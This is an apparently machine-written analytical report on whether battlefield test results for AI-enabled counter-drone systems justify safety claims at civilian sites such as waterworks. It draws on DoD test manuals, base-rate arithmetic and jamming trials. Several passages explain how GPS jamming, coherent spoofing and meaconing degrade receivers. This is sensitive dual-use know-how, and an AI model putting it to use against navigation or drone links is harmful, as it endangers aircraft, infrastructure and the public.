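# Whether test results for military AI systems support safety claims at civilian sites

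## What does it mean to carry a test result from military to civilian use?

Armed forces test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under battlefield conditions, and some of these systems later protect or run civilian sites such as power grids, waterworks and government buildings. The military test results are then used as part of the evidence for trusting the system there. How strongly they support that trust depends on what the testers measured and how closely the civilian setting resembles the military one. The fullest record is for counter-drone systems, which detect, track and identify drones and, in some versions, disable them.

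One such system is DroneArmor. The US contractor Parsons (2026) announced in January that a federal national security customer had deployed it along the country's southern border to protect personnel, communities and critical infrastructure. Parsons describes it as "military-grade" and says it passed rigorous government testing, which allowed it to go into operation. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Parsons Deploys DroneArmor C-UAS System at Southern Border*, it combines radar, cameras, radio receivers and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. It can jam a drone's radio link, take over the drone's controls or work with a physical weapon. Machine-learning software helps it track and identify targets, and Parsons says it can do both and act on the result autonomously.

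A waterworks manager in a border town who was offered the same system would want to know whether it will leave the police helicopter alone, whether the jammer will disturb the radio links between pumping stations, and what will land on the road when a drone comes down. Parsons' announcement gives no test conditions or pass mark, so the manager can't answer these questions from the word "passed". The announcement cites Technology Readiness Level 9, the top of a nine-level scale, but that scale measures technical maturity, not safety.

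### Moves under way in 2026

Offers of this kind are no longer unusual. In February 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates US counter-drone work, opened an online marketplace with a dozen systems. Civilian federal agencies can also buy there. The Department of War's *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition, First Purchases Total $13 Million* quotes an acquisitions officer who says customers can choose by "real-world test results and verified capabilities". Seapower's *Joint Interagency Task Force Announces Counter-UAS Marketplace* (2026) reported that the task force planned to add performance data from its own test and evaluation repository. An enlarged version of the marketplace followed in August. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches online marketplace for counter-UAS technology*, names law enforcement agencies among its intended users. However,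 the website's list of eligible buyers includes only federal procurement officers, military commands and cleared foreign defence ministries, so a town's water department would not qualify.

The U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 Marketplace strengthens allies' defense against drone threats* quotes the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, as wanting products for users "from the tactical edge to critical infrastructure protection". Some equipment itself moves between military and civilian sites. Joint Base San Antonio described a plan for National Guard units to use mobile counter-drone systems at the 2026 football World Cup. The same systems would then become part of defence plans for military installations and critical infrastructure.

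In France, a law of August 2026 lets approved operators of critical infrastructure detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated facilities. The government wants to offer the electricity company EDF and the railway SNCF a catalogue of approved equipment. C4ISRNet's *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reports that a test programme at Brétigny-sur-Orge, south of Paris, had listed 17 counter-drone systems by October. Denmark has begun to deploy a single system, made by Terma, to protect both military installations and essential services, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Denmark deploys Terma's integrated counter drone solution to protect critical infrastructure*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Commercial Firm Orders Drones To Defend Overseas Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a U.S. commercial firm placed a $20 million order to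 protect an oil and gas facility in the Middle East.

These moves rely on military results to different degrees. The French programme runs new evaluations with infrastructure operators in mind, whereas the American marketplace gives civilian agencies access to data that a military task force gathered or approved.

### Tests, settings and claims

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing the evaluation together with operational need, cost and schedule. That DroneArmor "went operational" means that someone decided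 to field it, which is only indirect evidence of its measured performance. An army under daily drone attack may sensibly field equipment with known faults. A waterworks that takes the army's decision as proof of safety also relies on the army's priorities, which may differ from its own.

In an operational test, the kind of people a system is intended for use the complete system in conditions meant to resemble real use. For the US armed forces, real use is combat. The United States Code (on govinfo) defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of its results. The test's purpose is to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users in combat.

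A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause more than a stated level of harm in a stated use and setting. For example, "In a year at this waterworks, the chance that the system disables a legitimate aircraft is below one in ten thousand" is a safety claim, even if no one can show that it is true. "DroneArmor is safe" is not a safety claim because it doesn't state a level of harm, a use or a setting.

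A system's operating conditions are the limits of place, weather, traffic, signals and task within which it is meant to work. Its operational profile is the list of situations it actually encounters and how often each occurs. An army outpost and a waterworks could have the same operating conditions (small drones, day and night, rain and wind) but very different operational profiles, if most drones near the outpost are hostile and nearly all of those near the waterworks belong to hobbyists, surveyors or the utility itself. For a machine-learning model, such a difference can amount to distribution shift, meaning that the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers trained or tested it on.

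Electronic warfare is the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to disrupt, deceive or detect an opponent's equipment, and defence against such use. The two most common forms here are jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, and spoofing, which sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. An enemy may jam a counter-drone system, and the system may itself be a jammer.

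### The assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to connect tests to safety claims. It consists of the claim, the evidence, and an argument for why evidence gathered in one set of conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

In a hypothetical test, 200 attack drones fly at a counter-drone system on a desert range, and the system stops 190. The army claims that the system will stop at least nine in ten such attacks on a desert base. It argues that the drones, terrain and operators on the range resemble those at the base. If a waterworks then buys the system, the test result is still true, but the argument from it to a safety claim is weaker. The waterworks has to argue that flights over open desert stand in for flights among pylons and rooftops, which is harder. It also wants to claim that the system will not harm legitimate aircraft, and if none flew in the test, the 190 successes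 have almost no bearing on that.

Richard and colleagues found the same weakness in a different problem. They drew 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and asked what those practices assume about the system under test. They focused on AI agents in military command, which are programs that pursue a goal, choose their own tools and sources, and may keep a memory between sessions. They concluded that such agents undermine the assumptions that connect test to use, so results can meet every procedural requirement without justifying conclusions about how the system will behave in the field. This conclusion rests on document analysis and a dozen interviews, with no experiments, and it concerns systems that change while they remain in military hands. The reasoning still applies fairly easily to relocated systems, because the change of location is obvious.

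Test evidence comes from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at the points sampled and with the measures chosen. It supports a claim about the system in use only as far as each of these four matches the system's actual use.

### The system, the surroundings and the standard of harm

A move to civilian use can break that correspondence by changing the system, its surroundings or the amount of harm that people will accept. Each change has a different remedy, so it helps to consider them separately.

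Two sites using the same counter-drone product may have different systems, because many of these products are software that connects other companies' equipment. Honeywell Aerospace has demonstrated its UNITAS software to the US military, local police, and state and city representatives. Military Times' *Honeywell Aerospace's counter-drone software unites data from multiple sensors into one* (2026) explains that customers can connect the sensors they already own. In a June demonstration of DroneArmor, Parsons (2026) linked one firm's infrared cameras, another's radio sensor and commercial radars to an autonomous gun mount, and offered the approach to both defence and infrastructure customers. A waterworks is unlikely to want the gun. With a cheaper radar and no weapon, it would have a different system under the same name, and a test result for the whole chain, from detection to shot, would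 no longer describe that system.

Sometimes the maker changes the design for civilian use. ASDNews' *DroneShield Launches SentryCiv* (2025) reports that DroneShield, which supplies jammers to the US military, also sells SentryCiv, a version that emits no signals, for utilities, government buildings and other non-military sites. SentryCiv therefore cannot jam a neighbour's equipment, but success with the company's military jammers is evidence about it only where the two share detection parts.

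Even an identical system will have different surroundings and operators at a civilian site. *The drone threat to water infrastructure*, in Wastewater Digest, warns water utilities that electronic defences can interfere with other activities in the area and that active defences can endanger other aircraft. It cites the airspace closures around El Paso, Texas, after border officers fired a laser at airborne objects. *DroneShield installs counter-UAS systems on U.S. military vehicles*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the company went from contract to live acceptance tests and trained operators on US Army vehicles in about 80 days, but those operators were military personnel. The tests did not cover a security guard who watches the same screen alone at night after months without an alarm.

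The standard of acceptable harm can change even when nothing else does. The long-range attack drones that Wastewater Digest describes carry warheads of 40 pounds (18 kilograms) or more and could wreck a control room, so stopping one may justify debris falling in a nearby street. When the intruder is a hobbyist's camera drone, the debris may do more harm than the drone would have. C4ISRNet notes that a falling drone could injure or kill people on the ground, which leaves companies unsure of their liability. The US military makes some allowance for this risk at home. *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase* (Scher, 2026) presents the DroneHunter, an AI-driven interceptor that catches a drone in a net and tows it away, as ideal for places where risk to civilians "must be minimized". That aim is sensible, but it doesn't set the acceptable level of risk that a testable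 safety claim needs.

A new radar requires new tests of the radar and its connections, and new surroundings require data from the site or somewhere very similar. A stricter standard of harm may not require new trials if the original testers recorded where the debris fell and which signals the jammer disturbed, because that data can be judged against the new limit. If they recorded only whether the drone was stopped, the old data can't be used this way.

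### Two starting positions

Many sellers and some buyers treat war as the hardest test there is. Dedrone, a counter-drone company, advertises a product in *Counter-Drone Defense Solutions & Systems* as "Battle-proven and safe for urban environments". The best support for this view comes from Ukraine. The maker of the P1-SUN, a $1,000 interceptor drone, says that it has neutralised about 2,500 drones there, according to The National's *How Ukraine became the go-to nation for interceptor drones in the Gulf* (2026). Security experts in Semafor's *Mideast should look to Kyiv for energy defense lessons* say that no other country has as much experience as Ukraine of managing an onslaught against its power plants. Power plants are civilian sites, so this experience somewhat weakens the usual objection that battlefields look nothing like utilities.

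A military test result can carry over to a civilian site if the site has the same requirements at a lower level. Engineers reason this way when they load a bridge beyond its expected traffic. An enemy who jams, adapts and attacks in large numbers exposes faults that a test range would miss, so a system that survives all that should have spare capacity at a quiet reservoir. But the result doesn't show that the system can meet a requirement that was absent in military use. The Ukrainian figures offer little evidence on this point, because the count of 2,500 comes without a count of interceptors that missed, struck the wrong aircraft or fell on houses.

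The opposite view is that a test result applies only under the conditions in which it was obtained, so anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to show that the conditions match. Richard and colleagues' checklist reflects this view, which also has support inside the military. Ross, whose task force runs the marketplace, told a forum in Maryland that defence, federal and law enforcement officials should identify their own threats and protection needs before they buy, according to ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross*. His advice suggests that he doubts one product record suits every customer, even though he promotes a common market.

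Taken literally, though, this second view would make testing pointless, because no working day exactly repeats a test day, and the fields and woodland at Brétigny-sur-Orge differ from a substation. Its defenders have to say which differences matter and why, then accept the old result wherever none of those differences applies. Richard and colleagues allow for this, since they think narrow claims with stated limits can hold where broad ones fail.

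Both sides can therefore accept every figure from Ukraine and still disagree about whether those figures support a safety claim at the waterworks. They differ on whether guarding it in peacetime is an easier version of the battlefield task or a task in which sparing harmless aircraft matters as much as stopping hostile ones. The easier-version view seems right for tracking a small, fast object through rain, but doubtful for telling a surveyor's drone from a saboteur's, because a system rarely has to make that distinction where hardly any surveyors fly drones.

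## What do military tests measure, and do the measures fit a civilian site?

Whether a military test yields any evidence about harmless aircraft depends on what the rules require testers to measure. The US rules are the best documented. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the procedure for operational tests of military equipment generally. Its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect the same day and adapts the procedure to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

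The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force had tested its aircraft for some seventy years. Developmental tests came first and checked a design against its technical specifications, with safety of flight as the main concern. Operational tests followed, which the National Academies committee called a "mission capability assessment". The committee found that the air force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. It knew of only a few cases, all involving AI added to programmes already in the field.

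When a seller tells a civilian buyer that a system passed its operational test, that result comes from the stage concerned with the mission. Much of the safety evidence may be in developmental test records that the seller never mentions.

### Effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality

Under the manual, testers judge an AI-enabled system on four criteria, which the Department of Defense instruction defines.

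Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in "contested, congested, and constrained" surroundings. An enemy makes surroundings contested, while regulations that limit the available airspace or radio frequencies make them constrained. Because the judgement covers the whole unit, the unit can still earn a good result if a counter-drone system mistakes a passing helicopter for a threat and an alert sergeant overrides it, keeping the base protected. A waterworks with one night guard can buy the same equipment, but it would not have the sergeant to correct the system's mistakes.

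Operational suitability is the degree to which forces can put a system into field use and keep it working. The definition lists fifteen considerations, including reliability, maintainability, wartime usage rates, logistics and training. Safety is only one of the fifteen, so an overall verdict of "suitable" is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand a physical, electronic or cyber attack and resume the mission. A utility that fears sabotage can use some of the evidence from survivability tests, particularly on cyberattacks.

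Lethality applies only to offensive equipment and is the degree to which that equipment can destroy, disrupt or degrade its target. For a counter-drone system, that would mean bringing down the drone or cutting its radio link. For lethality, the instruction also calls for an evaluation of collateral damage, "as appropriate". If the testers made one, a waterworks could look there for data on debris and disturbed signals.

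The manual treats system safety as one of several matters that inform the verdict on effectiveness and suitability. It gives the example of minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could unnecessarily harm "users, equipment, or other systems". That phrase doesn't mention people who live near the system. Because it is only an example, testers may still count harm to neighbours, but it doesn't oblige them to. Testers must plan how to assess safety in the functions that depend critically on AI, and must evaluate the consequences of system errors.

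The programme's manager decides which safety certificates the system needs, and the test team plans the supporting tests along with the other tests. A waterworks would probably learn more from the hazard analysis behind a safety certificate than from a summary of the four criteria.

British practice gives the safety argument more prominence. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to produce a safety case, a type of assurance case that must show a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for an army base would therefore describe the base's conditions, and a water company could check which of its own conditions were missing. The company would then know what further evidence it needed, though it would still have to find that evidence.

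### Four datasets, and the AI that the manual leaves out

The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset for machine-learning components. For a camera system that classifies flying objects, each would consist largely of labelled images.

- Developers use the **training** set to teach the model. The manual bars anyone from using it to judge operational performance.
- The **validation** set comes from the same population as the training set. Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the settings that control the learning.
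- The **test** set measures the finished model's capabilities and limitations. Developers and testers share it, and it may also come from the same population.
- The **independent test** set has no item in common with the other three, and testers withhold it from the developers.

Developers can't tune a model to the last set because it is withheld from them. The set must also allow for faulty inputs and contain unfamiliar examples, which show how well the model handles change. But it uses existing scenarios (the manual's example is defence planning scenarios) and has to represent military operations. If it contains no kites, crop sprayers or drones inspecting a power line, even a perfect score doesn't show how the model would classify them.

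Testers also have to define when they have tested enough, and the manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment of use. A civilian buyer such as a waterworks could make a similar comparison by recording data from its own sensors for several weeks, if the army let it see the test data.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces output such as text and images. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

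This exclusion covers the kind of equipment at issue here. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated defensive weapons, electronic warfare and active power management among the uses of reinforcement learning. A jammer that learned its tactics by trial and reward could therefore come with results from military tests that the manual's procedures did not cover. The same is true of a controller that a utility wants for its grid, or an AI agent built on a language model.

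### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The AI guidebook, published in February 2025, advises the government teams that run developmental tests. One of its main warnings is against relying on averages. Most physical systems change their behaviour smoothly within known limits, so engineers can test at selected points and estimate what happens in between. A machine-learning model may do well at two neighbouring points and fail badly between them, so standard statistical test designs tend to overestimate how predictable it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case with tests designed to provoke failure.

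Military and civilian users may need different parts of that result. The average is quite useful to a commander facing a swarm, because stopping most of the drones may save the base. At a civilian site, a claim that the system will never jam an air ambulance depends on the worst case.

Department policy also requires data and models to be accredited for a specific intended use, and the guidebook suggests asking what extra testing a new mission outside that use would need. A waterworks operator has to ask a similar question. However, when the guidebook came out, the department had issued no official guidance on accrediting data for machine learning.

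A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers autonomous systems that act physically, and it does consider bystanders. It warns that inadequate safety testing could lead to systems that kill or injure service members, allies or bystanders, and that safety is harder to ensure when bystanders are nearby. It also estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces can combine in billions or trillions of ways, so testers can try only a sample of the combinations.

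The same guidebook treats a change of mission as a testing problem. It gives the example of an autonomous vehicle designed for American roads that the military then needs in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left. The parent instruction goes further and provides for follow-on operational tests when a system is given a new environment or mission. By the Pentagon's own reasoning, a move from a desert base to a city reservoir would be grounds for testing again.

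That reasoning is limited in practice. Follow-on tests generally don't apply to programmes on the urgent pathway or the "middle tier" pathway, which exists to field equipment quickly. The instruction also binds only the department and its components, so it doesn't require a town that buys the system to repeat any tests.

### Fewer testers since 2025

The rules themselves appear to have changed little. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows the instruction with its original date of December 2024 and no amendment. The log doesn't list every manual, so it is weak evidence that the AI manual is unchanged. The Department of War has added a manual on cyber testing during development, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), in force since February.

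The workforce has changed much more. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the instruction and the AI manual and oversees the testing of major systems. The office then had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The order left it 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, compared with 126 authorised civilian positions before the cuts.

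The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of those removed had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, provides stronger evidence in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. Staff named electronic warfare as a particular gap, which is a concern for anyone relying on tests of jammers. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but they did not confirm any such case.

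Two other changes affect what a civilian buyer can expect. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The testing office has also withdrawn its reports from public view (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

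Hegseth said of his wider acquisition reforms, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A utility that buys the same equipment also takes on the acquisition risk, but it gains little from the lower operational risk if it seldom sees a hostile drone.

### Mission success against harm over years

Even a fully staffed testing office would judge systems by the four military criteria, but civilian safety claims are about different things. A waterworks, for example, needs claims about injuries to the public and interruptions to the water supply over, say, ten years of continuous running.

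Some military test results do help with safety claims at civilian sites. Findings on reliability, maintenance and the operator's screen can carry over where the equipment and its users are similar. Testers who follow the manual also measure two things a utility would want to know: how often a system performs unintended tasks, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

Harm to the public is harder to assess from a military test. Test ranges keep the public away, so an absence of injuries there is very little evidence about the risk to people at a reservoir beside a housing estate. A test can also record a bystander's injury without treating it as a mission failure. A civilian safety claim would have to count that injury even if the system had stopped every drone.

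A military trial also lasts only days or weeks, whereas equipment at a waterworks may run for years while its software changes, its sensors age and the guards who trained on it leave. The manual requires a plan for monitoring the fielded system, with criteria that trigger new tests, and it has testers help detect changes in the system's input data promptly. But these duties fall on the military programme, so after a sale to a utility they lapse unless somebody takes them over by contract.

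The manual encourages ways to disengage a misbehaving system or return it to a safer mode, but whether switching a system off is safe depends on what it does. Switching off a counter-drone jammer protects aircraft and radio links, but it also leaves the site undefended for a while. Switching off software that runs the pumps could cut off the water. A test in which soldiers could shut a system down at will therefore doesn't show that shutting it down would be safe at a pumping station.

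### When nearly every object is harmless

The AI guidebook describes three common measures of a system that sorts objects into classes. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct. Recall is the share of real threats that it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real threats. The guidebook warns against relying on accuracy alone, with the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. The model is almost always right, but it is useless because it misses every attack.

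Suppose a counter-drone system flags 95% of hostile drones and 1% of harmless objects. All figures in this example are hypothetical. Half of the objects the system tracks at a military base under attack are hostile, compared with one in 10,000 at a waterworks. This share is called the base rate. The table shows the results when the system tracks a million objects at each site.

| | Base under attack | Waterworks |
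|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile drones | 500,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 475,000 | 95 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |

At the base, 99% of alarms are true, compared with under 1% at the waterworks, where there are about 105 false alarms for every true one. Recall is identical at both sites, and accuracy is higher at the waterworks, even though an alarm there is very weak evidence of an attack. A seller could truthfully quote recall or accuracy without revealing this difference to the buyer. Quoting the 99% precision from the base would be even more misleading, because that figure depends on how often hostile drones appear there.

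The same result follows from a short rule. An alarm multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by the rate at which the system flags hostile drones, divided by the rate at which it flags harmless objects:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (0.95 ÷ 0.01) = odds before × 95

An alarm raises the odds from 1:1 to 95:1 at the base, but only from 1:9,999 to about 1:105 at the waterworks.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system caught every hostile drone, only about one alarm in 101 at the waterworks would be true. For even half the alarms to be true, the system would have to flag no more than about one harmless object in 10,500, instead of one in 100. A trial with a few hundred harmless flights can't establish a rate that low, and a military trial built around attacks may include hardly any harmless flights.

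The example is also favorable to the system because it assumes that both rates would stay the same at a civilian site. The 1% depends on which harmless objects the testers used, and a lake with many gulls may produce more false alarms than a desert. Hostility also depends on intent, which sensors can't detect directly. If a saboteur and a surveyor fly the same model of drone along the same route, a system that flags the saboteur's drone will probably flag the surveyor's too.

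The burden of false alarms depends on the response each one requires. If the waterworks' sensors track 300 objects a day, the guard gets about three false alarms daily and a true one roughly every five weeks. If each alarm only requires a look at a camera, the early warning may be worth the interruptions. But the guard may learn to expect a bird and respond slowly when an alarm is real. The Department of Defense AI guidebook includes workload, fatigue and response time among the human factors in safety engineering. Measuring these with soldiers at a base where almost every alarm is real would give misleading figures for the waterworks guard.

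Automatic response is much harder to justify. If the system jams or shoots at everything it flags, more than 99 in 100 of its targets at the waterworks will be harmless. The operators could require a second sensor with the same error rates to flag the object too before the system acts. If the two sensors' mistakes were unrelated, that would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones in the million objects, so slightly more than half of the actions would still be mistaken. The real share would probably be higher, because a large bird that sets off a false alarm on radar may also set one off on a camera.

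A commander who has kept friendly aircraft out of the area might reasonably let the system act on its own at the base, where seconds count and nearly everything it flags is hostile. The same test report doesn't justify letting it do so at the waterworks. A guard there would have to check each alarm before the jammer came on, and the manager would need evidence that a guard at that site can do this in the time available.

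## What does performance under electronic warfare show about peacetime safety?

A seller who calls a counter-drone system battle-proven may mean that it kept working while an enemy jammed it. Few civilian products face such a test, so the result deserves some weight. How much depends on what the jamming did to the equipment, and on whether anything at the civilian site would affect it the same way.

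### How jamming and spoofing work

Satellite navigation is easy to attack. A receiver calculates its position and the time from when signals from several satellites arrive, and those signals are very weak when they reach the ground. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Research and Development Update* (2026) points out that GPS signals are also unencrypted. This makes them easier to imitate.

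The damage from jamming depends on the jammer's power and on how closely its frequencies overlap those of the satellite signal. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, estimate it with a standard formula. If the receiver's filters let the whole satellite signal through, the formula reduces to:

signal quality under jamming = 1 ÷ (1/Q + R × K)

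Q is the signal quality without jamming, measured as signal power divided by noise power per hertz of bandwidth. R is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the satellite signal's power, and K measures the overlap in frequency.

A buyer can't judge how hard a jamming test was from a report that gives only the jammer's power, because the effect also depends on how that power is spread across frequencies. Suppose a jammer's signal reaches a receiver with good reception (45 dB-Hz) at 1,000 times the strength of the basic civilian GPS signal. If the jammer spreads its power evenly over 20 megahertz, the receiver keeps about 39% of its signal quality. If the jammer puts the same power into a single tone at the centre of the GPS signal, the receiver keeps about 3%.

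*Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers of an annual Norwegian test, distinguishes two forms of spoofing. In coherent spoofing, the false signals line up with the real ones, so the receiver treats them as a continuation with a very slight shift. In incoherent spoofing, the receiver suddenly sees a different set of satellites, which makes the attack easier to detect. An attacker can also record real signals and rebroadcast them late, which is called meaconing. The European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025) explains that meaconing is harder to detect because the signals are authentic.

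Jamming a drone's radio link drowns out its controller's commands. Noise can hide a drone's echo from radar, and a transmitter that copies the radar's pulse and sends it back late can make the radar show an object that isn't there.

An AI model that uses these sensors may get too little data, or data with a pattern absent from its training. A classifier with a fixed list of answers must still output one of them. Heublein and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the type of jamming in a recording, and the classifiers assigned unfamiliar signals to the closest type in their training data, such as noise or spoofing.

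Armed forces publish few details of their jamming trials, but the Norwegian test shows some of the conditions such a trial can vary. The organisers changed the type of signal, the frequency band, the bandwidth (from 0.1 to about 100 megahertz), and the number and position of transmitters. In one series they raised the power in small steps from about eight millionths of a watt to 50 watts. They log when each transmission starts and stops, so participants can match the transmissions to their own records of position errors, clock errors and lost signals.

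### The argument from harder to easier

Anyone who treats war as the hardest test assumes that more disturbance never improves a system's performance. If that is true, a system that works under heavy jamming will also work at a reservoir with little jamming.

This reasoning holds where the only difference between the reservoir and the front line is that the reservoir gets less of the same disturbance. In one Norwegian run with rebroadcast signals, the estimated signal quality fell almost steadily as the transmitter's power rose. A receiver that kept accurate time at 50 watts should therefore do so at five watts from the same transmitter and distance. Such a result could help a waterworks beside a motorway, where passing vehicles may carry jammers. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (Heublein, Raichur and colleagues, 2025) describes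 a sensor station on a German motorway that looks for these jammers, which can hide trucks from toll systems. If their signals are like the ones in the military trial, only weaker, the military result is good evidence for the waterworks.

More power doesn't always make a test harder. In a Norwegian spoofing run, changes in the waveform made signal quality jump up and down while the power stayed roughly the same.

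A weak attack can be more dangerous than a strong one. TechSpot (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which engineers raised the strength of a spoofing signal over about 40 minutes. The test site's position on a map drifted into the Norwegian Sea, while the engineers measured the difference, in nanoseconds, between a satellite-controlled clock and an undisturbed one. A power grid or mobile network that suddenly loses its satellite signal can switch to a backup clock, but if a false signal looks valid, the equipment may keep distributing the wrong time. Passing a heavy jamming test by switching to a backup therefore doesn't show that a system would notice a slow drift.

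### Disturbances that a jamming trial leaves out

Much of what confuses a counter-drone system at a civilian site, such as gulls, hobby drones and wireless routers, produces signals that the system may mistake for a target. This is a different problem from jamming, which hides targets.

*Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with radio sensors. In an experiment at George Mason University, the researchers built a detector that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. They trained it on recordings of linked drones and of ordinary background signals in rooms with working Wi-Fi. It confirmed 59 of 60 linked drones and rejected all 20 background recordings, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 99.2%. But when they tested it on 60 recordings in which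 the controller was on and the drone was off, it reported a linked drone in 30 of them.

When the researchers added such recordings to the training data, false confirmations fell to 35%, and the detector still confirmed 90% of linked drones. A stricter threshold cut false confirmations to 5%, but the detector then confirmed only 40% of linked drones and gave no verdict on 42% of all recordings. Most of the difficulty came from one model of drone. For the other two models, the detector confirmed 97.5% of linked drones and made false confirmations in 2.5% of the controller recordings.

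This was a small indoor study with three consumer drones, a simple detector and antennas no more than 2.5 metres away, so the percentages won't apply to commercial products. The gap in the test matters more. A controller that someone has just switched on may justify an alarm at the front whether or not a drone is in the air, but near a reservoir it may belong to a teenager changing the batteries. A trial can include any amount of jamming without testing whether a controller alone should trigger an alarm at a civilian site.

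Buildings and lawful transmitters cause other problems. Heublein, Raichur and colleagues list reflections, trees, buildings, different sensors and new jammer models among the reasons a classifier may do worse on new data. When a signal is reflected, the receiver gets several delayed copies along with the original. Tiras and Altinoluk (2025) report in *CrossRF* that systems which identify drones by small peculiarities in their radio signals become much less accurate when the radio channel changes.

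Some lawful transmitters are powerful enough to disturb drones directly, including the defender's own interceptors. ASSURE's *A56 Final Report* (2021), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that drones stay 1,200 metres from airport surveillance radar. So a civilian site may have at least as much radio interference as a test range in some bands.

### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others?

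Heublein and colleagues recorded radio signals at two test areas on the same Norwegian island. Classifiers trained and tested in one area identified the type of interference correctly in 97% to 99% of cases. In the other area, the same classifiers were right in only about 4% to 37% of cases. The second area had different surroundings and types of jamming that were rare or absent in the first, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Training on data from both areas restored accuracy to 97–99%.

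These classifiers only had to identify the type of interference. A receiver may keep its position fix under a jammer that a classifier mislabels, so the figures don't measure how well navigation equipment withstands interference. The figures are relevant to a system that selects its countermeasure by type of attack.

Researchers have studied the question more closely with image classifiers, and many use deliberate attacks that make small changes to a picture so that the model gives the wrong answer. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models that others had rated as robust to one type of attack, in which no single pixel can change by more than a set amount. The models' robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower than that rating suggested on average across several types of attack, and 23.5 points lower against whichever type hurt each model most. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via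 Bandit Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that training on one attack helps against that attack, but that there are trade-offs between different types of robustness.

Ordinary changes in the data are a separate matter from attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which concerns models that find changes between satellite pictures, cautions that its attack tests don't establish robustness to natural corruption. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) examined how training against attacks affects models that rely on a misleading cue. A standard example is a model that recognises water birds partly by the water behind them and fails when the background changes. In theory and in experiments on artificial data, they found that such training could increase or reduce that reliance,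 depending on how closely the cue matched the right answer in training and how easy the cue was to learn.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, retrained image classifiers to cope with one kind of image damage at a time, such as noise, blur or snow. Across 15 kinds of damage, they found that a repair for one rarely weakened the model against the others. That is encouraging for a buyer who worries that preparing a system for war makes it worse in peacetime. But all 15 kinds were computer-generated and left the object itself unchanged, so a model that recognises drones perfectly through snow could still mistake a gull for a drone.

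None of these image studies tested a military system, so a waterworks can't use them to estimate how much performance its own system would lose. But together with the Norwegian results, they make it unreasonable to assume, without a test, that a system that withstands jamming will also cope with birds or crowded radio bands.

### What the system does after losing its link

Suppose an interceptor drone loses contact with its operator while it chases a target. An army may want it to finish the chase using its own camera, because otherwise the enemy could defeat every interceptor by jamming its signal. Over a town, the same behaviour means nobody can call the interceptor off if the target turns out to be a surveyor's drone. A civilian tester would therefore record a serious hazard in a flight that a military tester would record as a success.

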